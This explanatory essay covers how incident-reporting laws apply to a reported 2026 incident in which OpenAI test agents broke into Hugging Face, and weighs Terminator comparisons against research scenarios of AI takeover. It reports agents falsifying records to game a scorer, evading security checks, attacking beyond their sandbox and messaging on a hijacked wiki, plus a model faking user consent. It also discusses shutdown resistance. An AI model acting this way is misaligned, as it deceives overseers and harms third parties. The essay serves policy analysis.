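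It is harder to say whether the law covers the agents' deception. The agents falsified records to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer and, according to The Next Web, METR found that they evaded automated security checks at both companies. A lawyer could call this deception against the developer's monitoring. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The lawyer would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law contains no test for that.

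State officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts, so he may not have known about the falsified records. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

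If the break-in had qualified under every law, the deadlines would have been as follows. The last column counts from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Covers the break-in? | OpenAI reports to | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, according to state officials | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 4 August |
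| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but without fines until August | Disputed | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days under the code | 25 July |

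OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates. The public might have learned less from a compulsory report, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only a yearly summary without names. Hugging Face had no duty to report under these laws. California accepts reports from members of the public, but on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

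SB 53 has other rules for models used inside a company. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the risk of internal models circumventing oversight, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That part of the law therefore covers loss of control even when no one is injured, but it depends on what a company has promised.

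### Do the European rules reach an unreleased model?

The harm fits Europe's rules. The agents broke into another company's servers, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear whether the rules cover the model, because OpenAI has said that the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it never released.

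Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event "likely falls outside" the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and the duty to report in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

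There are three possible replies, and none settles the matter.

1. The code asks companies to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and the code itself gives the Act's definitions priority. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

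2. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, however, and OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sandbox.

3. Other models took part. KQED quotes OpenAI's first statement, which named GPT-5.6 Sol along with "an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, its share in the attack might be enough, because the Act also covers harm that a model causes indirectly.

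The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concerns a dormant German-language site, one of the wikis that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts there in two months. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the case but would not say when. Nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, so it may have been voluntary.

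The wiki case exposes a different gap in the laws. The agents stole nothing and caused no measured harm. The Next Web concludes that a model behaving in ways nobody intended, without a concrete consequence, "has no obvious reporting clock".

### Reporting requires recognition

Every deadline starts when the company notices something, so a reporting law cannot help with agents that nobody sees. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's own monitoring, found the agents on the German wiki. The code partly addresses this with a request that companies look for incidents in news reports, social media and research papers.

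The wording of the reporting deadline matters most when a company sees a threat and misclassifies it. In California, the deadline runs from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, it runs, at the latest, from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes New York's wording as one of the changes legislators won from the governor, whose proposal had followed California's. A company that knows the facts but classifies them as a "test run" could argue that it has discovered no incident, though this argument is weaker in New York and Illinois than in California.

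The difference would have mattered on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after responders had found the message board. None of the laws would have required a report then, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone. If the laws had also covered serious warning signs, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the fourth day of the attack.

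Writing a report would have meant explaining the message board to people outside the team. That might have alerted the leaders who did not know about it in July, though a report alone would not have stopped the tests.

### Where the gaps come from

Requiring death or injury before a loss of control counts could reflect the influence of films, where people know they have lost control of a machine because it starts killing them. But the American laws set the same condition for the theft of model weights, which is something a human spy would do and rarely features in stories about robots. In SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, weight theft also counts if it causes property damage, while a loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury. The chapter uses this definition only to help decide which employees it protects, so the difference may be an accident of drafting.

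A simpler explanation is that laws on accidents commonly use injury as a threshold. The European rules clearly show the influence of such laws. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, a manufacturer has 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents. The AI code gives companies 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Only its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart among the medical device deadlines.

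European product law, which aims to protect the people who buy and use a product, also uses release onto the market as a standard category. A faulty prototype toaster usually endangers only the factory that built it, but a prototype AI agent with internet access can damage a company that has never done business with its developer. Küsters points out that aviation solved this problem by giving accident investigators authority over test flights as well as certified aircraft.

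The American definitions resemble the stories in one respect. They require the 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage to come from "a single incident" involving "a frontier model", which suits a disaster with one cause and one date. If a thousand copies of a model did $2 million of damage at each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but lawyers could dispute whether this was one incident or 600. The phrase need not come from fiction, since insurance policies also set limits for each event, but like a story with a single villain, it fits diffuse agents poorly.

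The deception clause probably came from AI research. In 2024, researchers reported that some models had deceived their developers in tests, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had already mentioned deceptive systems. Deception is the only one of the four events that does not depend on harm, which suggests that lawmakers accept an early warning when researchers can describe it precisely.

Some drafters of AI laws may well have pictured Skynet while they wrote. The wording cannot prove what they had in mind, but it shows little sign of that influence. For comparison, the OECD's "Skynet Day" entry classifies the break-in as an AI incident because it harmed property. The OECD's definition of an incident has no high threshold, so the event qualifies despite its lurid label.

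### The charge of speculation

Some critics think that laws like these concentrate on dangers nobody has seen. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that SB 1047, an earlier California bill by Wiener, focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the next month and asked for rules based on evidence of how AI systems are developing. An analysis for the California State Assembly later described SB 53 as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

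The break-in weakens part of this criticism. In September 2025 California's law described a model that evades its developer's control and carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, and ten months later OpenAI's agents did both. The size of the harm remains hypothetical, since no known incident of this kind has killed 50 people or cost $1 billion. Lofgren's point about priorities also still holds, because a law about frontier models does little for someone rejected by a biased hiring program.

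The effort to keep the rules modest may have made them more speculative. New York's legislature had passed a broader definition, under which companies had to disclose, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The July break-in would probably have met that test. But Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise adopted much of California's language. As a result, the final definition mostly covers disasters that have not happened and leaves out smaller incidents that have already occurred.

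California could still change its definition. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of which models and companies it covers, but not to the definition of which events count as incidents.

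A lower threshold would lead companies to report many events that turn out to be harmless. The EU code uses "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, and it asks for data on near misses only as background to a report on an actual incident. If companies had to report every near miss, officials would need enough staff to sort the reports. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

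## Is it misleading to compare AI risk to The Terminator?

The comparison is misleading about what a dangerous AI would look like but fairly accurate about why one might turn on its makers. In *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. AI safety researchers do worry about systems that resist people who get in their way, but they don't expect armed cyborgs. Whether the comparison misleads people therefore depends largely on whether they think of the cyborg or of Skynet resisting shutdown, and no well-known study has measured this.

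### Why critics want to drop it

The best-known argument against starting discussions of AI from films comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought the films misled people even though they didn't believe what they saw.

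One reason the comparison can be misleading is that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to pick one. A plot combines many specific details, but its short name makes it look like a single idea. If a plot depends on 20 independent details, each 80% likely, the whole plot has about a 1% chance of happening.

People who ask "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" also skip the hardest step, which is working out which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky described this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* needs about 100 bits, people should have about 98 of them before they discuss it at all. Once they do discuss it, they think in the film's terms, asking who would win the war and forgetting to ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or how well anyone could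 predict them.

Finally, Yudkowsky claimed that people treat the film as a historical case. Asked to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened. He gave no data for this, but Vicsek and Pinter's students did something similar when they used films they thought unrealistic as their main examples of a bad future.

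The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more worried about policy. Its *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, argues that false fears could lead governments to over-regulate or spend time on unnecessary rules. These fears could also distract from problems that make poor stories, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and fragile digital infrastructure.

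These views come from workshop participants, and the report includes no measurements to support them. Recent laws on frontier models show little sign of the influence the participants feared. The report also describes many popular stories as being about technology that is decades or even centuries away. That turned out to be wrong for at least one kind of story, since software escaped its operators' control eight years later.

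Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, thinks the mistake is to read the stories literally. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues that writers give a machine whatever qualities the drama needs. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, looks like an attractive woman because the plot requires a man to fall in love with her, and her design is not a prediction about robotics. Hermann prefers to read such machines as metaphors. HAL can stand for organisations that blame human error because they can't admit their own flaws.

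She worries most that literal readers forget the people behind AI. She borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that human choices didn't shape AI systems. In her view, the real dangers come from governments and companies that use AI to score, manipulate, exploit and watch people.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Hermann. Describing it as the work of a "rogue AI" leaves out the people who switched off the models' safeguards and let the tests continue after an alert. But she also wrote that machines do not have intentions, which is harder to apply here. METR read reasoning in which agents planned the attack in order to learn how their test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, whether or not the agents' planning counts as an intention.

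*Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, comes from fiction. Even if that history is right, it doesn't settle whether the risk is real, because people can get a correct idea from a bad source.

### Failures that would not look like a revolt

Other critics object that the film shows the wrong disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly defeats humanity. He described two other ways to fail:

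1. AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and what they actually want slips away. An AI trained to produce results that look good on video, for instance, will produce good-looking videos. People may not be able to tell that anything is wrong.
2. Some AI systems try to gain influence. Those that succeed spread, much as living things that reproduce well do, and in the end they come into conflict with people.

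Vox covered the essay under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that this kind of phrasing misled readers into thinking no robot armies would take over. In his view, an AI that controlled everything important would control the armies too.

Christiano conceded much of this. By "influence" he had meant control of the military as well as persuasion, and he agreed that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". He still preferred to describe the earlier period, because by the time robots are killing people it is too late to act. He also thought picturing killer robots makes the problem look too easy. It leads people to ask how to stop an AI from killing everyone, when the harder task is to specify a goal for an AI whose work they can't judge. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could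 Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that any vivid story about one risk, including Christiano's, could stick in readers' minds until they thought it was the only risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of an AI disaster in which the machines never revolt. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can reliably buy coffee because many others earn a living by supplying it and buyers have wages to spend.

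If AI does most of the work, companies and governments depend less on people. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to use one part of society to correct another.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the growth hides the change. In a worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic needs. Neither requires any AI to break a rule or plot with others.

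This scenario is the hardest to recognize for anyone who expects danger to resemble *The Terminator*, because for a long time the main visible sign might be a booming economy. The closest fictional parallel is *The Machine Stops*, in which people also lose control by becoming dependent on technology. Unlike the story, the scenario is a forecast based on economic reasoning, which its critics doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A war, a financial crash or a serious AI accident could interrupt that progress.

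### The case for the comparison

The fullest defence of the comparison is *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022), a pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The essay reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The films have the same premise, and the robots are incidental.

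Skynet attacks people to protect itself, not because it hates them. In the first film it classifies all people as a threat, and in the second it defends itself when they try to shut it down. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals have the same reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Critics of the comparison usually object that real AI would not hate people. In a 2021 podcast that skluug quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program does call humanity a plague.

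The essay also answers other objections to the comparison. The films involve time travel, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about that. The war in the films is a fairly even fight. A far more intelligent AI would probably not allow one, which would make the real risk worse. A speaker who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines that kill everyone will confuse the audience or look evasive.

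skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids to show that films can help. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, and work on asteroid defence won lasting support from both American parties. But Ord said only that the films coincided with the support, and the public had also seen the Jupiter collision.

*The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), a column by the journalist Matthew Yglesias in his newsletter Slow Boring, argues that the films fairly depict the political difficulty of stopping AI development. In the second film, Sarah Connor destroys the research that would lead to Skynet. The third film reveals that she only delayed it, because the American military and its rivals have reasons to keep building such systems. Yglesias thinks the same is true in reality, since a country that stopped alone would leave the work to its competitors.

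He admits that people who saw the films once, 20 years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger's android, so he wants speakers to add immediately that they mean Skynet. The comparison then works only for listeners who hear and remember the correction.

Yglesias also argues that if researchers who dismiss AI risk complain about the films, researchers who worry about it should use them. He cites a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". The complaint suggests that the films frighten people, but it doesn't show that they teach people anything accurate.

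James Cameron, who directed the first two films, has defended them as a warning. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI* quotes his 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV, in which he said he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He feared an arms race that ends with computers fighting too fast for humans to step in. He also thought companies would teach AI greed and armies would teach it paranoia.

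James Cameron probably didn't mean *The Terminator* as a forecast. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), Fortune's version of the AP story on "Skynet Day", repeats the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream. His views have shifted. Winter Is Coming, a fan site, quotes him listing superintelligence, nuclear weapons and damage to the natural world as three existential threats, then wondering whether superintelligence might be the answer.

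In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner has a simpler explanation for the comparison's popularity. Experts and the public turn to fiction because history has few examples of technology that threatens everyone. That reason has been weaker since July 2026, because speakers can now point to real AI agents that broke into companies.

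### How far Skynet resembles the scenarios

The rules used earlier for fictional machines make the disagreement more precise.

| | Body | Hostile | Human-like | Single | Open revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cyborg in *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skynet | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's first scenario (measurable goals) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Christiano's second scenario (influence-seeking) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
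| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | No | No |
| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

The defenders are right that Skynet has no body and that its hostility is a means of survival. This removes much of the difference between the film and Christiano's second scenario. But someone who knows the plot well would still look for one system that attacks openly on one day, and none of the bottom four rows includes such an attack.

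The two sides also have different aims. skluug wants people to grasp that AI risk matters a great deal, and a film about the near-extinction of humanity conveys that quickly. Yudkowsky wants people to think accurately about an unfamiliar subject. The comparison may well convey the importance of AI risk without helping people think about it accurately.

### Dismissing a warning because it sounds like a film

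Critics of AI safety sometimes use the film to mock the field. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the field into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The joke implies that a worry resembling a film must have come from it.

A likelihood ratio shows what is wrong with this, and also with the opposite mistake of treating the film as a prophecy:

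odds after learning of the film = odds before × P(film exists if the danger is real) ÷ P(film exists if it is not).

Writers would probably have told stories about rebellious machines whether or not AI was a real threat. *R.U.R.*, a play in which robots wipe out humanity, dates from 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the film's existence should hardly change anyone's mind. skluug thinks people write such stories because AI really might turn on humanity, which would push the ratio a little above 1. By this formula, sounding familiar doesn't make a warning less likely to be true.

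A recent example is the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, a column by Steven Greenhut in the Orange County Register on 18 September 2026. R Street is a think tank that favours limited government. Greenhut was responding to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. He also mentioned another employee's estimate, which he described as a more than 10% chance that "robots" will destroy the human race.

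Greenhut then cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that had counted 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. In one, an AI simulated consent by inserting fake user messages into a conversation, then told the user that the messages were genuine. This was deception by software, with no robot involved. Greenhut wrote that the findings read like the moment before Skynet becomes self-aware, and added that all technologies have good and bad sides.

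The column is less dismissive than its headline. Greenhut did not call the incidents fictional, and he found his own conversations with an AI agent creepy. He argued against new laws on the grounds that legislators who struggle to modernise a motor vehicle department's computers can't control systems that even their creators don't understand. He could have made this argument without mentioning *The Terminator*, and his references to the film mainly made the evidence sound entertaining.

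Scientific journals have also dismissed the risk without referring to films. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. The paper's title hints at the standard reply, that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. People accept this reasoning for aircraft, which engineers test for very rare failures.

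It is not known whether the comparison causes people to dismiss AI risk. Vicsek and Pinter only raised the possibility, and Bingaman and colleagues' experiment with film villains measured support for AI in general. Neither study tested whether mentioning *The Terminator* affects whether people believe an accurate report of an AI incident.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

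Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, has argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she says that pop culture has "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2023. Such critics also suspect that technology companies benefit from the focus on future systems because they would rather discuss machines that don't exist than the ones they sell.

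Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before the experiments, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

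Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

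If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
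| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
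| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Of the seven results on immediate harms, only the drop of 0.42 in the second study suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

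This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. The ratings in the table let people worry more about everything at once, whereas a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage, and the experiments did not use films.

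*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like descriptions of AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

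Zoe Lofgren objected to this kind of priority in California's SB 1047. Greenhut's column contains a small piece of evidence against her objection. California already had a law on catastrophic AI risk, and its governor had recently signed others to protect children from AI and require chatbots to disclose what they are. A state can evidently address both catastrophic risks and present harms, although this doesn't show what its legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

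### Better stories

Many critics of *The Terminator* want to replace it with other stories. Participants in the Royal Society's workshop suggested depicting intelligence without a single body, such as bee and ant colonies, businesses and social networks. An ant colony resembles 1,200 agents sharing work on a message board much more closely than Skynet does. The participants also proposed stories about everyday uses of AI and stories that present uncertainty honestly.

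The participants knew why such stories are rare. Studios approve films that resemble earlier hits, and a perfect world makes a dull plot. This may help explain the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among their students. The participants did not want to control what people write, and some thought scientists could use the familiar films to introduce a more accurate account.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories were missing. The academics, from fields that included computing, literature and ethics, thought that popular stories swing between threats and miracle cures. They wanted more about health care, the environment, social justice and ordinary chores, told by a wider range of people. One suggested testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and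 seeing whether it still makes sense. Others wanted young people to learn forecasting so they could think through how different futures might come about.

The test about software is useful because it removes the robot. But several of these experts had their own picture of AI, which has since proved wrong. They called human-level AI a question for science fiction and wanted stories about narrow systems that do one task. One dismissed the idea that AI could replace humans as "absolute nonsense". A public that had learned only those "realistic" stories would have been worse prepared for the agents of 2026 than one that remembered *Colossus*. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about stories, not the stories themselves.

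Yglesias would rather have more popular films than more careful ones. He suggests adapting Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* so that journalists could explain why the three laws of robotics don't work. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) also defends the genre, arguing that its ideas can adapt to new kinds of AI, though it notes that apocalyptic stories may damage confidence in useful AI. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* give more detail about how software might deceive its makers. *Slaughterbots* showed that campaigners can present diplomats with a new picture of a threat.

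No well-known study has tested whether any of these makes people better at noticing a dangerous system.

The best evidence that a report of a threat can change what people notice comes from a factual report. Anthropic already had records of its own break-ins but found them only after OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure gave its staff a reason to search and an example to search for, a hacking test that had reached the internet. A short story with the same technical detail might have given them the example a year earlier, but it probably would not have persuaded the company to search.
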